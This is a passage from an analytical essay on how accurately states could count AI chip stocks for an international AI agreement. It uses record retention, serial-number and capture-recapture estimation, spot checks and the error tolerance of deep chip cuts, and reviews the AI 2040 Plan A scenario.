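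By 2031 some of the remaining servers have failed. Technicians take working parts from some machines to repair others, and a recycler buys the rest. Scher and colleagues proposed certified destruction because somebody could otherwise repair broken chips and run them at an unmonitored site. Losing purchase records makes a count too low, but losing scrapping records can make it too high by including chips that no longer exist.

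Unlike chip records, which can lapse, graphite from a reactor that closed in 1990 would yield the same estimate of the reactor's plutonium production in 2060 as in 2030, as long as nobody had moved the blocks.

However, some evidence about chips improves with time. When investigators catch a smuggler, they often learn about earlier sales. This is partly why Epoch AI assumes a higher detection rate for chips than for some other illicit trades. Someone counting chips in 2030 might therefore know more about smuggling in 2024 than anybody did in 2025.

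Other evidence exists only if somebody gathers it at the time. Epoch AI based its 2024 range of 38 to 150 vendors in China on journalists' counts. Fewer reports gave such numbers in 2025, so the analysts widened the range to 20 to 200, and its top went from about four times its bottom to ten times. This is the closest thing to a measurement of how missing evidence affects a chip estimate, although here the evidence was never collected, not lost.

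### Which estimates would survive?

Estimates of total sales would survive best, because You and colleagues do not need shipping files to make them. Most of their sources are public, and libraries, stock-market regulators and news archives keep them for decades. An analyst in 2040 could probably repeat the calculation for Nvidia's 2024 sales with roughly the same error as today.

This works less well for companies that publish little. You et al. begin their series for Amazon's chips in 2024 because they found too little evidence about earlier years. Even for 2024, they estimate shipments of the older models at 500,000 to 1 million. Amazon presumably knows the figure, but if it lost its records, outsiders could not replace them.

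If chip records lapse, estimates of who received the chips would lose the most accuracy. Public accounts contain little information about individual buyers and almost none about what those buyers did with the chips. A late count could therefore be fairly accurate for the world total but poor for any one country.

Governments could measure this loss cheaply now. They could ask Nvidia for its 2022 shipments by customer, keep the figures secret, and have analysts estimate them from public sources alone. Comparing the estimates with Nvidia's figures would show how much accuracy the private records add, much as the blind test at Trawsfynydd tested the graphite method.

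### A model of the loss

How much a missing record matters depends on how much of the stock it covers. Suppose a country buys chips for five years, and each year buys g times as much computing capacity as the year before. If it bought one unit in the first year, it bought g units in the second, g² in the third, and so on. The two oldest years then hold this share of the total:

share = (1 + g) / (1 + g + g² + g³ + g⁴)

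If the records for those two years have also disappeared, and the best remaining estimate of what the country bought then is wrong by 50 percent, the total will be wrong by half of those two years' share.

The best current value for g is about 2.5, Epoch AI's estimate of yearly growth since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. With g at 2.5, purchases over the five years are 1, 2.5, 6.25, 15.6 and 39.1 units, for a total of 64.4. The two oldest years account for 3.5 units, or 5.4 percent of the total, so a 50 percent error in their combined figure changes the total by 2.7 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other values of g.

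| Yearly growth in purchases | Basis | Share held by the two oldest years | Change in total from a 50 percent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | All sales since 2022 | 2.5 percent | 1.3 percent |
| 2.5 times | All sales since 2024 | 5.4 percent | 2.7 percent |
| 2.3 times | Nvidia's total capacity since 2019 | 6.8 percent | 3.4 percent |
| 1.5 times | Illustration | 19 percent | 9.5 percent |
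| None | Illustration | 40 percent | 20 percent |
| Purchases halve | Illustration | 77 percent | 39 percent |

Only the top three growth rates come from data, and all three are Epoch AI estimates. The rate of 3.3 is higher than 2.5 because it includes the surge of 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI did not find the slowdown statistically significant and thinks it may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

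Actual sales broadly agree with the model. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 0.28 million H100-equivalents in 2022, 1.29 million in 2023, 5.31 million in 2024 and 11.2 million in 2025, with the last quarter incomplete. The first two years hold 8.7 percent of the total, so a 50 percent error in them would change the total by about 4.3 percent. Their true share is slightly higher, because the series leaves out Amazon, AMD and Huawei before 2024. The share is also shrinking quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs alone reached about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than all recorded sales in 2022 and 2023 combined.

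The assumed 50 percent error is a guess, and it overstates what lapsed records would add, because estimates of old sales are uncertain even with all of today's evidence. For H100s sold in the third quarter of 2023, Epoch AI's range is 16 percent below to 18 percent above the central figure. If lapsed records raised the error in the 2022 and 2023 estimates from about 20 percent to 50, the error in the total would grow by only about 2.6 percentage points. For a single country's purchases, the error could easily exceed 50 percent, since the range for smuggled chips is already far wider than that.

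The model also assumes more lost records than the law allows. Chips bought in the two oldest of five years are between three and five years old, so the law still requires exporters to keep their records. If sales grow 2.5-fold each year, only about 1 percent of all the capacity ever sold is more than five years old. While sales keep growing this fast, the legal expiry of records hardly affects a count, and any serious loss would have to come from firms that close, ignore the rules or never recorded the true buyer.

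### What if purchases slow down or stop?

World sales can grow quickly while a particular country's purchases stall, as happened with Nvidia's legal sales to China. Shipments of the H20 fell from about 362,000 chips in the first quarter of 2025 to 17,000 in the third, after the United States required licences for it and China then restricted imports. Epoch AI's series shows about 155,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia's China models for 2022 and 2023, 144,000 for 2024 and 80,000 for 2025.

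The first two years therefore hold 41 percent of this stock, almost the same share as in the model with no growth, and a 50 percent error in those years would change the estimated stock by about 20 percent. If Nvidia sold no more of these models, exporters could lawfully discard the files for 79 percent of the capacity by the start of 2030. The effect on China's whole stock is smaller, because most of its Huawei and smuggled chips are newer. The same 155,000 H100-equivalents are less than 9 percent of the estimated 1.8 million that China held at the end of 2025.

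A complete halt in purchases would be more serious. The next table assumes that a country's purchases grew for five years and then stopped, for example because of a war or an embargo, before anyone agreed on a baseline. It also assumes that exporters discard their files after exactly five years and that every chip keeps working.

| Years since purchases stopped | Share of stock with no export file (growth of 2.5 times) | Change in total from a 50 percent error | Share with no export file (no growth) |
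|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 percent | 0.8 percent | 20 percent |
| 2 | 5.4 percent | 2.7 percent | 40 percent |
| 3 | 15 percent | 7.6 percent | 60 percent |
| 4 | 39 percent | 20 percent | 80 percent |
| 5 | 100 percent | 50 percent | 100 percent |

After rapid growth, a delay of up to two years loses very little accuracy, because the files that expire cover few chips. The loss then rises steeply. The country bought 61 percent of its capacity in the final year before the halt, and the files for that year all expire between four and five years after the halt. If a treaty were negotiated within two or three years of a halt, nearly all the important records would still be in place. After five years, there might be none outside the owner's own books.

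### How long do chips last?

The second table assumes that chips never fail, which overstates the share of old chips. Their service life is uncertain. You et al. expect three to six years, but Epoch AI notes elsewhere that the exact figures are controversial and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use. If every chip failed at exactly six years old, the share of the stock with no export file four years after a halt would be 29 percent instead of 39 percent.

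Retirements therefore limit the error from lost purchase records, but someone has to estimate how many chips have been retired. Ignoring retirements, as Epoch AI does, is safe only while sales keep growing quickly.

Suppose that 3 to 10 percent of chips fail each year. This range is an assumption, because operators rarely publish failure rates for whole fleets. After five years of purchases growing 2.5-fold each year, 89 to 97 percent of all the chips bought would still work. Five years after purchases stopped, 53 to 83 percent would. Even with a perfect list of purchases, an inspector's midpoint estimate of the number still working could then be off by more than 20 percent in either direction, unless the owner could show each working chip and account for each dead one.

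Estimates could err in either direction. Owners who cannot buy new chips have good reason to repair old ones and run them for longer, so a fleet might outlast the service lives that analysts observe during a boom. A government might also claim an ordinary failure rate and keep chips that it reported as failed. A cooperative operator's repair logs could narrow the range considerably, but most of the relevant chips are too new for anyone to have observed a full service life.

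### Could old chips become more important?

Because the stock of AI chips has grown rapidly, old chips are a small share of it, but there are still many of them. Half of the 2022 and 2023 sales would be nearly 800,000 H100-equivalents, more than the median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. However small a percentage of the stock it was, an error of that size would worry Scher and colleagues, whose limit for unmonitored chips is 16 H100-equivalents.

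They also argue that better algorithms and data steadily raise the capability of a model trained with a given amount of computation. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability halves every year. After five years, 50,000 hidden H100s could train a model that would take 1.6 million H100s today. If progress were slower, the equivalent number of chips would be much smaller.

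Whether algorithmic progress matters depends on what the count is for. Better algorithms help declared and hidden chips equally, so they don't change a country's share of total computing capacity and would have little effect on an agreement that divides capacity between rivals. If an agreement is meant to prevent anybody from training a dangerous model, the same missing chips would become a greater concern each year, even if no further records disappeared. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on algorithms partly to slow this effect.

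They expect delay to cause another problem because chip-making may spread beyond the few companies that now dominate it. More manufacturers would mean more sets of records to collect, and probably more firms that close without leaving any. They give no estimate of how quickly this would happen. For now, a few large sellers and server makers hold most of the important records and could preserve them long before any treaty required it.

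## Could serial numbers and sampling replace lost records?

If the sellers' records disappear, the chips will still carry their makers' serial numbers. Statistics might then help inspectors estimate how many chips exist, much as isotope ratios in graphite let them estimate plutonium they never see. In the Second World War, analysts used the serial numbers on captured tanks to estimate how many Germany had built. Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching two samples and checking how many fish appear in both. Applying either method to chips is an extrapolation from those fields. Most proposals for chips rely on comparing their serial numbers with a list, so they need at least one record to survive.

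### How analysts counted German tanks

In early 1943 a group at the American embassy in London began studying the markings on captured German equipment, which manufacturers had numbered so that they could trace faults and supply the right spare parts. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes the group's work and compares its results with German production records that became available after the war.

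Suppose a factory numbers its products 1, 2, 3 and so on, without gaps, and the captured ones are a random sample. The standard estimate of the total is then

N = m + m/k − 1

where N is the total, m is the highest number in the sample and k is the number of items in it. The highest number seen is probably a little below the last one made. The formula corrects for this by adding roughly the average gap between the numbers in the sample.

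Shortly before the Normandy landings, the Allies wanted to know how many Panther tanks Germany was making, but had only two to examine. Each rubber tyre on the wheels carried the number of the mould that had shaped it. On one of the tanks, about 20 tyres came from a single company, and their highest mould number was 77. The formula gives

N = 77 + 77/20 − 1 ≈ 80 moulds

The analysts made similar estimates for the other two suppliers of that tank's tyres. They asked British manufacturers how many tyres a mould could produce, allowed for spares, and concluded that Germany was building about 270 Panthers a month by February 1944. German records show 276 for that month.

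The method's precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on whether the factory made a thousand items or a million. With 20 serial numbers, there is a 95 percent chance that the true total is no more than 16 percent above the highest number seen. With 100, that margin falls to 3 percent.

| Product | Serial-number estimate | Other Allied estimates | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks per month, June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
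| Tanks per month, June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| Tanks per month, August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |
| Tyres per month, early 1943 | 175,500 | 900,000 to 1.2 million | 186,100 (average for 1943) |
| Trucks, 1942 | 97,300 | about 200,000 | about 79,800 |

The serial-number estimates were far better than the alternatives, but they were not always close. The worst errors occurred when equipment was missing from the sample. Estimates of assault guns were 71 percent too low for 1942 and 62 percent too low for 1943, largely because field teams had neglected to collect their markings. Markings on the guns themselves gave a more accurate figure at the time, but the analysts did not adopt it. Combining all the evidence in one calculation, as Göttsche proposes for nuclear programmes, would have forced them to address the contradiction.

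The first estimate of V-2 rocket production was at least 670 by mid-September 1944, when Germany had made 1,900. Many of the uncounted rockets were test models, which Germany had numbered in a separate series and never fired at England or Belgium. Later V-2 estimates, which covered only new production, were never off by more than 17 percent.

Component numbers led to the opposite error with the V-1 flying bomb, implying that Germany had produced 18,000 in June and July 1944. It probably finished no more than 6,000 because it lacked sheet metal for assembly. An analyst who estimated finished chips from processor dies could make the same mistake if memory were scarce.

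### What do chip numbers count?

According to NVIDIA's guide *How to Locate the Serial Number of an NVIDIA GPU* (2023), every one of the company's graphics processors has a printed serial number, which server software can usually read as well. One example lists three processors in the same computer, with 13-digit numbers from about 1.560 trillion to 1.565 trillion. Applying the formula to these numbers gives an estimate of 2.1 trillion processors, so if the examples are genuine, the digits cannot be a simple running count. They may combine a count with codes for the product, factory or date, but the guide does not explain how NVIDIA assigns them.

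The method could still work if chip makers used codes. German tyre makers used letters for the month and year of manufacture, and analysts decoded them by putting the tyres in order of serial number. Phoenix, for example, used the twelve letters of "FONIX HAMBURG" for the months. Tank makers often left the end of a block of 100 numbers unused, and analysts noticed this because few captured tanks had numbers near the top of a block. With enough chip numbers, analysts could probably find similar patterns, especially as some servers also report a processor's production date.

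If serial numbers are random, the highest one seen has no connection with how many chips exist, so it can't be used to estimate the total. Some products may not have a usable serial number. A contributor to the developer-forum thread *Nvidia gpu serial numbers* reports that software returns "N/A" for GeForce consumer cards, and suggests using the UUID instead, an identifier meant to be unique worldwide. A unique identifier is enough to tell whether two inspectors have seen the same chip, but not to estimate a total from the highest number.

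Even if chips were numbered in perfect sequence, their serial numbers would not show how many chips most countries have. Serial numbers on German tanks showed Germany's own output, but those on Nvidia chips in China would show only Nvidia's worldwide total, which analysts can already estimate fairly well.

Serial-number sampling would be more useful for Huawei, because estimates of its 2025 output range from 200,000 to 812,000 Ascend chips. If Huawei numbered one model consecutively, analysts could take a random sample of 50 chips and be 95 percent confident that the total was within about 6 percent of the highest serial number in the sample. But Huawei may not number its chips that way, and Beijing could tell it to change the system. Foreign analysts would also struggle to get a random sample. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate.

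### Counting with two overlapping samples

Capture-recapture does not need consecutive numbers, only a way to recognise an item seen before. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, releases them, and later catches a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake. The estimate is

N = (n1 × n2) / r

where n1 and n2 are the sizes of the two samples and r is the number of items in both.

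Suppose inspectors read the serial numbers of 20,000 chips in one country. A second team, choosing chips independently, reads 5,000 numbers and finds that 1,000 are already on the first list. The estimate is

N = (20,000 × 5,000) / 1,000 = 100,000 chips

An overlap of this size gives a margin of error of about 5 percent either way. The method looks attractive for a late count because it doesn't use the owner's purchase records.

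The estimate depends on every chip being equally likely to appear in a sample, or at least on the second sample being independent of the first. If both teams visit the same well-known data centres, their samples will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. If one team visits cloud companies and the other visits universities, the samples will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high.

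### Chips that nobody samples

Now suppose the country also keeps 50,000 chips in a building that neither team knows about. The two samples are the same as before, so the estimate is still 100,000, but the true total is 150,000.

| Chips that can be sampled | Chips never sampled | Estimate | True total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | None |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 110,000 | 9 percent too low |
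| 100,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 | 33 percent too low |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 67 percent too low |

Larger samples make this worse, because they reduce the stated margin without reducing the error. If each team read 50,000 numbers, they would expect to have 25,000 in common. The estimate would still be 100,000, but the margin would be less than 1 percent.

Sampling a few of the hidden chips would not help much either. If each hidden chip were a tenth as likely to be sampled as each of the others, the two teams would read about 21,000 and 5,250 serial numbers, with 1,005 in common. The estimate would rise to about 110,000, which would account for only a fifth of the hidden chips.

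The wartime analysts had an advantage over peacetime inspectors. Germany did not choose which of its tanks the Allies captured, but the owner of a data centre would decide, within whatever the agreement allowed, which rooms inspectors entered. The wartime sample was still skewed. Almost 60 percent of the first tyres came from aircraft, many of them brought down over Britain, although aircraft tyres were only 15 percent of production. The analysts could correct for this because they could tell which tyres came from aircraft.

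Black-market evidence is skewed too. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS describes the data as patchy and probably unreliable. Two brokers might advertise the same servers, and a laboratory that bought smuggled chips for its own use would have no reason to advertise them.

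Capture-recapture might be more useful for estimating how many smuggling operations exist, though this is again an inference. It would address the weakest number in Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips, the guess that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered. Gregory Allen's 2025 testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, *DeepSeek*, cites reporting by the news site The Information on eight smuggling networks. If investigators had separately identified ten networks, and two were on both lists, the formula would give a total of 40, of which the two lists had found 16, or 40 percent. With only two networks in common, the margin of error would be enormous. The estimate would probably also be too low, because journalists report on investigations and investigators read the news, so the lists would overlap more than independent ones.

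### Copied serial numbers

Both methods also assume that each serial number belongs to the item it is attached to. Allen quotes a December 2024 investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already sent to China and attached the copies to other servers, so that the missing ones appeared to be present.

*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 Justice Department press release, describes a larger alleged scheme, the Supermicro case. Prosecutors say the defendants set up thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive the manufacturer's auditors. Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and attach them to replicas. Surveillance cameras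 recorded them. These remain allegations, but they show how easily someone could attempt to defeat a check that relied on labels.

Copied serial numbers would make capture-recapture underestimate the stock. Suppose the owner in the earlier example knew which numbers the first team had read, and put copies of them on another 1,000 chips in the second sample. The overlap would double to 2,000 and the estimate would halve to 50,000. Inspectors could detect a copy if they saw the same number in two places at once, but not if the original was somewhere they never went.

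Reading the serial number from the processor would immediately expose a non-working dummy, but an owner could alter the software to report a false number. On chips that have a secret key, a message signed with that key would be harder to fake.

### Can chips already sold report where they are?

Much current work on chip identity aims to verify where chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a chip that exchanges signed messages with servers around the world. Because signals take time to travel, the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. Anyone who extracted the chip's signing key could fake its location.

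The authors expect this to require newly made chips or a second processor installed beside an existing one. To install the processor, someone would first have to find the chip. Their plan therefore starts with declarations, inspections or monitoring of chip factories, then uses location checks to keep track of the chips. The checks would protect an existing baseline, but they could not create one from chips that nobody had found.

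Software could track more of the chips already sold. CNAS recommends that the US government require foreign owners to prove periodically that their chips are not in China as a condition of importing more. This would give owners a reason to report their older chips too. Shilov reports in *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* that Nvidia has developed fleet-management software that can track the location of its processors, but customers choose whether to use it, and someone hiding chips would not.

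Inspectors could learn something from a missing report only if they knew that the chip existed. Suppose a manufacturer's list contained a million serial numbers and 900,000 of those chips reported their location. The other 100,000 could be hidden, switched off or broken. If between 3 and 10 percent of chips failed each year, 9 to 27 percent would be dead after three years, so failures alone could explain all the missing reports.

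### Sampling from a surviving list

The best use of sampling is the spot check that Baker proposed for chips, in which inspectors draw serial numbers from a list of what the factory sold. A hidden chip is as likely to be drawn as any other, because the list includes it wherever it is now.

Small samples would be enough to expose large gaps. If 5 percent of the chips sold to a country were missing, a random sample of 59 serial numbers would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If inspectors drew 100 serial numbers and the owners could produce only 90 of the chips, the inspectors could estimate that 10 percent of the stock was unaccounted for, give or take 6 percentage points. They would have to check each chip's identity electronically, because smugglers have tampered with stickers, and the owners would have to account for chips they said they had scrapped.

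The list would need to show each chip's buyer as well as its number. A chip sold to a company in Malaysia and then smuggled into China would be listed under Malaysia, so inspectors would discover that it had left Malaysia but not where it had gone. Huawei's own chips would appear only on Huawei's list. Manufacturers should be able to afford to keep such a list, since ten million 13-digit numbers take up about 130 megabytes, and the file would still fit on an ordinary laptop with a buyer and a date added to each number.

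## How accurate must a baseline be to support an agreement?

A spot check against a surviving sales list can show that about 5 percent of a country's chips are missing. Whether the other side should sign anyway depends on how many chips that 5 percent represents, how deeply the agreement cuts stocks, and what the missing chips could be used for.

### The same percentage can hide very different amounts

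*Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2002) cites an official American figure of 90.5 tonnes for US production of weapons-grade plutonium. An error of 2 percent is 1.8 tonnes, enough for about 226 weapons at 8 kilograms each, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a first bomb. For a programme of 40 kilograms, roughly the size of North Korea's, an error of 2 percent is 0.8 kilograms, a tenth of a weapon. To keep the error below one weapon, inspectors would need to know the North Korean total to within 20 percent and the American total to within 0.009 percent.

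One extra weapon would also matter much more in some agreements than in others. If North Korea agreed to freeze its arsenal, the difference between five weapons and six might be tolerable. If it agreed to give up all its weapons, an undercount of one would leave it a nuclear power.

In 1995 the Russian physicist Anatoli Diakov gave two estimates, a few weeks apart, of Russia's weapons plutonium. The first and second figures were 125 and 150 tonnes, and he later stood by the lower one. The 25-tonne difference was enough for about 3,500 warheads, more than twice the 1,700 that the United States and Russia each agreed in 2002 to keep deployed. Wood and colleagues thought an uncertainty this large would matter mainly in the future, as the two arsenals shrank.

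Reprocessing limits how far inspectors can reduce such a gap. At Hanford, the chemical plant recovered between 95 and 99 percent of the plutonium in the fuel, and Wood and colleagues put the resulting uncertainty at 1 to 2 percent of production. They therefore considered an error of 1.4 percent across Russia's 13 reactors accurate enough. But that standard reflects what was achievable rather than how much hidden plutonium an agreement could withstand. Even if graphite samples revealed Russia's reactor output exactly, an uncertainty of 1 to 2 percent in 125 tonnes would amount to enough plutonium for about 160 to 310 weapons.

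The blind test at Trawsfynydd shows how much plutonium can be uncertain at a single reactor. PNNL estimated that the reactor had made 3.63 tonnes, with a standard error of 5.2 percent, and the estimate was within 0.3 percent of the operator's record. If the standard error was right, a match that close would happen only about once in 20 attempts, so a negotiator should not expect it again. One standard error is 189 kilograms, enough for more than 20 weapons.

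Chips differ from plutonium in that their owner can use them repeatedly. A hidden stock of plutonium is enough for a certain number of bombs, whereas a hidden stock of chips provides a certain amount of computation every day. Scher and colleagues' figures for reaching their proposed training limit of 10^24 FLOP give a simple rule:

days to reach the limit ≈ 11,700 ÷ number of H100s

China held about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If 2 percent of them were missing from the baseline, those 36,000 could reach the limit in about eight hours when connected in one cluster. For a country with 10,000 chips, the missing 2 percent would be 200 chips, which would need 58 days.

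### Deep cuts magnify the error

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that the United States and China could agree to each destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reaches some level of capability. He thinks a broader agreement would be better because it would leave the chips available for safety research and ordinary business. But inspectors can confirm that a chip has been destroyed much more easily than they can confirm what a working chip is computing.

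Suppose that inspectors miss 5 percent of a country's chips, and the country destroys 90 percent of the ones they counted. It keeps the missing 5 percent and a tenth of the other 95 percent, for a total of 14.5 percent of its original stock. A reply to Greenblatt made the same point using the rounder figure of 15 percent. In general, if u is the share of the stock that nobody counted and d is the share of the counted chips that the country destroys,

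share remaining = u + (1 − u)(1 − d) = 1 − d(1 − u)

The agreement was meant to leave a share of 1 − d. The country therefore has more than it should by a proportion of

excess = u × d / (1 − d)

In the example, this is 0.05 × 0.9 / 0.1, or 45 percent. The table shows what a country would have left after cuts of different sizes.

| Agreed cut | Intended remainder | 1.5 percent uncounted | 5 percent uncounted | 20 percent uncounted |
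|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 50.8 percent | 52.5 percent | 60 percent |
| 90 percent | 10 percent | 11.4 percent | 14.5 percent | 28 percent |
| 99 percent | 1 percent | 2.5 percent | 6 percent | 20.8 percent |

The formula also gives the accuracy needed for a chosen tolerance. If negotiators would accept a remaining stock up to 10 percent larger than intended, inspectors could miss up to 10 percent of the chips before a 50 percent cut, but only 1.1 percent before a 90 percent cut and 0.1 percent before a 99 percent cut.

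An estimate can also be too high, which would hurt an honest country. If a rival overestimated the country's stock by 5 percent and demanded that it destroy 90 percent of the estimated number, the country would be left with 5.5 percent of its chips instead of 10. If the rival demanded 99 percent, the country would have to destroy more chips than it owned and would appear to be cheating when it could not. South Africa was in a similar position while inspectors could not reconcile its uranium accounts.

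The same percentage error would be less acceptable to China than to the United States. If the United States holds 72 percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, it has about 14.4 million. A 5 percent error could leave 720,000 of those uncounted, four times the 180,000 that China would be allowed after a 90 percent cut. Beijing would therefore have good reason to insist on a much more accurate count of American chips than Washington needed of Chinese ones.

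### Could intelligence agencies count to within 5 percent?

Greenblatt thinks that intelligence agencies on either side could probably estimate the other side's chip stock to within 5 percent fairly easily, and that this would be enough for a minimal agreement. He does not expect governments to start hiding chips until late, so ordinary business records should still exist. He suggests that each government could help by demonstrating its holdings during negotiations.

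The American evidence supports him. Epoch AI's model, after some adjustment, came within about 7 percent of Nvidia's disclosure, and an agency with access to the sellers' financial records should do better. Chinese intelligence would not automatically have that access, but Washington could offer it.

In the reply to Greenblatt, the writer noted that SemiAnalysis's and Bloomberg's estimates of Huawei's 2025 production differed by 50 percent, and doubted that either country's intelligence services would do better than independent researchers within the next few years. The writer thought the true figures might become clear if both governments wanted them to, but that each could reasonably distrust documents the other's chip makers had prepared, especially with little time to check them.

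A 5 percent error either way on China's 1.8 million H100-equivalents gives a range 180,000 wide, whereas Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips alone is 1.3 million wide. An agency that knew China's legal supply exactly but ignored smuggling would miss about a fifth of the stock even at the bottom of that range. Greenblatt's assumption about timing also fails for these chips, because smugglers began hiding them from American officials years ago.

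But they were hiding them from Washington, not from Beijing. Since the trade is legal inside China, Beijing could probably collect invoices from the buyers. An error of 5 percent therefore looks plausible if China cooperates and unlikely if the United States has to estimate China's chips from outside. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's help, which suggests that they don't already have an adequate system.

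### What does Plan A's 98.5 percent refer to?

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The two countries take joint control of new chip production, locate existing chips, and move them all to data centres that the other side can audit. Daniel Kokotajlo's team, which wrote the scenario, expects the two countries to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, contributed to the scenario, so his account is well informed but not independent.

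The strongest argument for so high a figure is that most AI chips sit in very large data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Kokotajlo's team would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, also report that about 99 percent of AI computing capacity is in large data centres that governments could declare. Outsiders have found only some of these data centres. Epoch AI's satellite-based list covered 44 percent of world capacity in September 2026, so much of the remaining 55 percent in large data centres would have to come from declarations and sales records.

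According to a passage from the scenario's supplement on covert projects, quoted by a reader in an online discussion, China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with 80 percent confidence. The median was reportedly about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, ten times the number sold by the end of 2025. If the supplement based its percentages on roughly that stock, the figures compare as follows.

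| Published figure | Share of world capacity | H100-equivalents, out of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5 percent of chips located | 1.5 percent missing | 3 million |
| Top of the supplement's range | 1.4 percent | 2.8 million |
| Median hidden stock | 0.75 percent | 1.5 million |
| Hidden stock in one branch of the story | 0.25 percent | 500,000 |
| Bottom of the supplement's range | 0.1 percent | 200,000 |

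On this reading, 98.5 percent is close to the pessimistic end of the range, and Kokotajlo's figure of 99 percent is close to the middle. These percentages are shares of the world's chips, but Astral Codex Ten also writes that the United States could be confident of knowing where at least 98.5 percent of China's chips were, which is a very different claim. If China had a tenth of the world's capacity, or 20 million H100-equivalents, 1.5 million hidden chips would be 7.5 percent of its stock and 2.8 million would be 14 percent. The American auditors would have located between 86 and 99 percent of China's chips, unless China had obtained some of the hidden ones from other countries. With 7.5 percent uncounted, a 90 percent cut to the counted chips would leave China with 16.8 percent of its original stock.

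The supplement's estimate also assumes that both governments act competently and that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal. Starting three years before would give China 56 percent more chips to choose from if its purchases grew 2.5-fold each year, and three times as many if its purchases were flat. The estimate counts what China could divert without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation, so American officials might still have strong suspicions. The median also doesn't account for the chance that they discover the project later.

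Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, disputes the claim that such an agreement would not require trust. Each side would still have to trust the other's baseline declaration, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, and whoever settles disputes. He adds that the AI Futures Project concedes that many of the verification systems needed do not exist yet. His objection is strongest for chips that China makes itself, because both the sales list and the declaration would come from the Chinese side. For chips made by TSMC and sold by Nvidia, the auditors would have records that China had not written. Friedman also argues that no amount of monitoring can give a government a reason to stay in an agreement once technology, leaders or the balance of power have changed, so a more accurate baseline would not meet this objection.

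### Why might a million hidden chips be tolerable?

A stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents is more than twice the median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Kokotajlo's team still calculates that a covert project of roughly this size would need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage. They reason that computing capacity drives AI progress and that the declared projects would have about a hundred times as much. In the scenario, declared capacity keeps growing while the hidden chips wear out.

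Better algorithms are the main threat to this argument, because a covert project can copy them from published research but cannot get chips that way. Kokotajlo's team would therefore let computing capacity grow but severely restrict research on algorithms. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that chips and algorithms would still improve. Eventually somebody might be able to train a dangerous system on an ordinary university department's hardware, and then no baseline could be accurate enough. The scenario therefore treats the agreement as a way to gain a decade or two.

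One critic in the online discussion objected to judging the hidden stock by its share of the total. If simulating a human brain takes one petaFLOP (10^15 calculations) per second, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run at least 1.5 million brains at once. The one-petaFLOP figure is a rough guess, and someone with enough hardware might still not know how to build such a simulation. But the objection shows that the ten-year estimate would fail if somebody found a method that worked well on a small fraction of the world's chips, whatever the declared projects were doing.

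Tom Davidson, another researcher, criticised the growth in declared capacity, which he called "dry tinder". The additional chips make any hidden stock relatively smaller, but if the agreement collapsed, their owners could quickly use them for the research it had prevented. A high tolerance for hidden chips therefore increases this risk, because the agreement needs a large declared stock to keep the hidden one insignificant.

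### Sixteen chips in 120 days

Scher and colleagues set a much stricter standard. Their proposed treaty would give states 120 days to inventory every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. By the rule above, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the training limit, so any cluster small enough to escape the inventory would be slow. A cluster of 1,000 could reach the limit ten times in 120 days, so the proposal sets a day-10 deadline for clusters of that size.

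Inspectors could not enforce this standard by statistical sampling. If China had 1.8 million chips, all on a surviving sales list, and hid 17 of them, inspectors would have to draw about 290,000 serial numbers at random to have a 95 percent chance of including a hidden one. If 1.5 percent of the chips were missing, 199 serial numbers would give them the same chance. Sampling can test an estimate of the total, but to find a 17-chip cluster inspectors would need a declaration, an informant or a search.

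The proposal's ban covers only concentrations of chips, so 100,000 H100s in 6,250 separate lots of 16 could stay outside the inventory. That is safe only if nobody can train a powerful model on scattered chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised training run used advanced AI chips and reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of frontier models. The essay also cites an estimate by Kokotajlo's team that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and personal computers. A baseline can therefore probably leave out consumer devices. The evidence about scattered AI chips is less reassuring, because it comes from what small groups have tried so far and doesn't show what a government could do with 100,000 of them.

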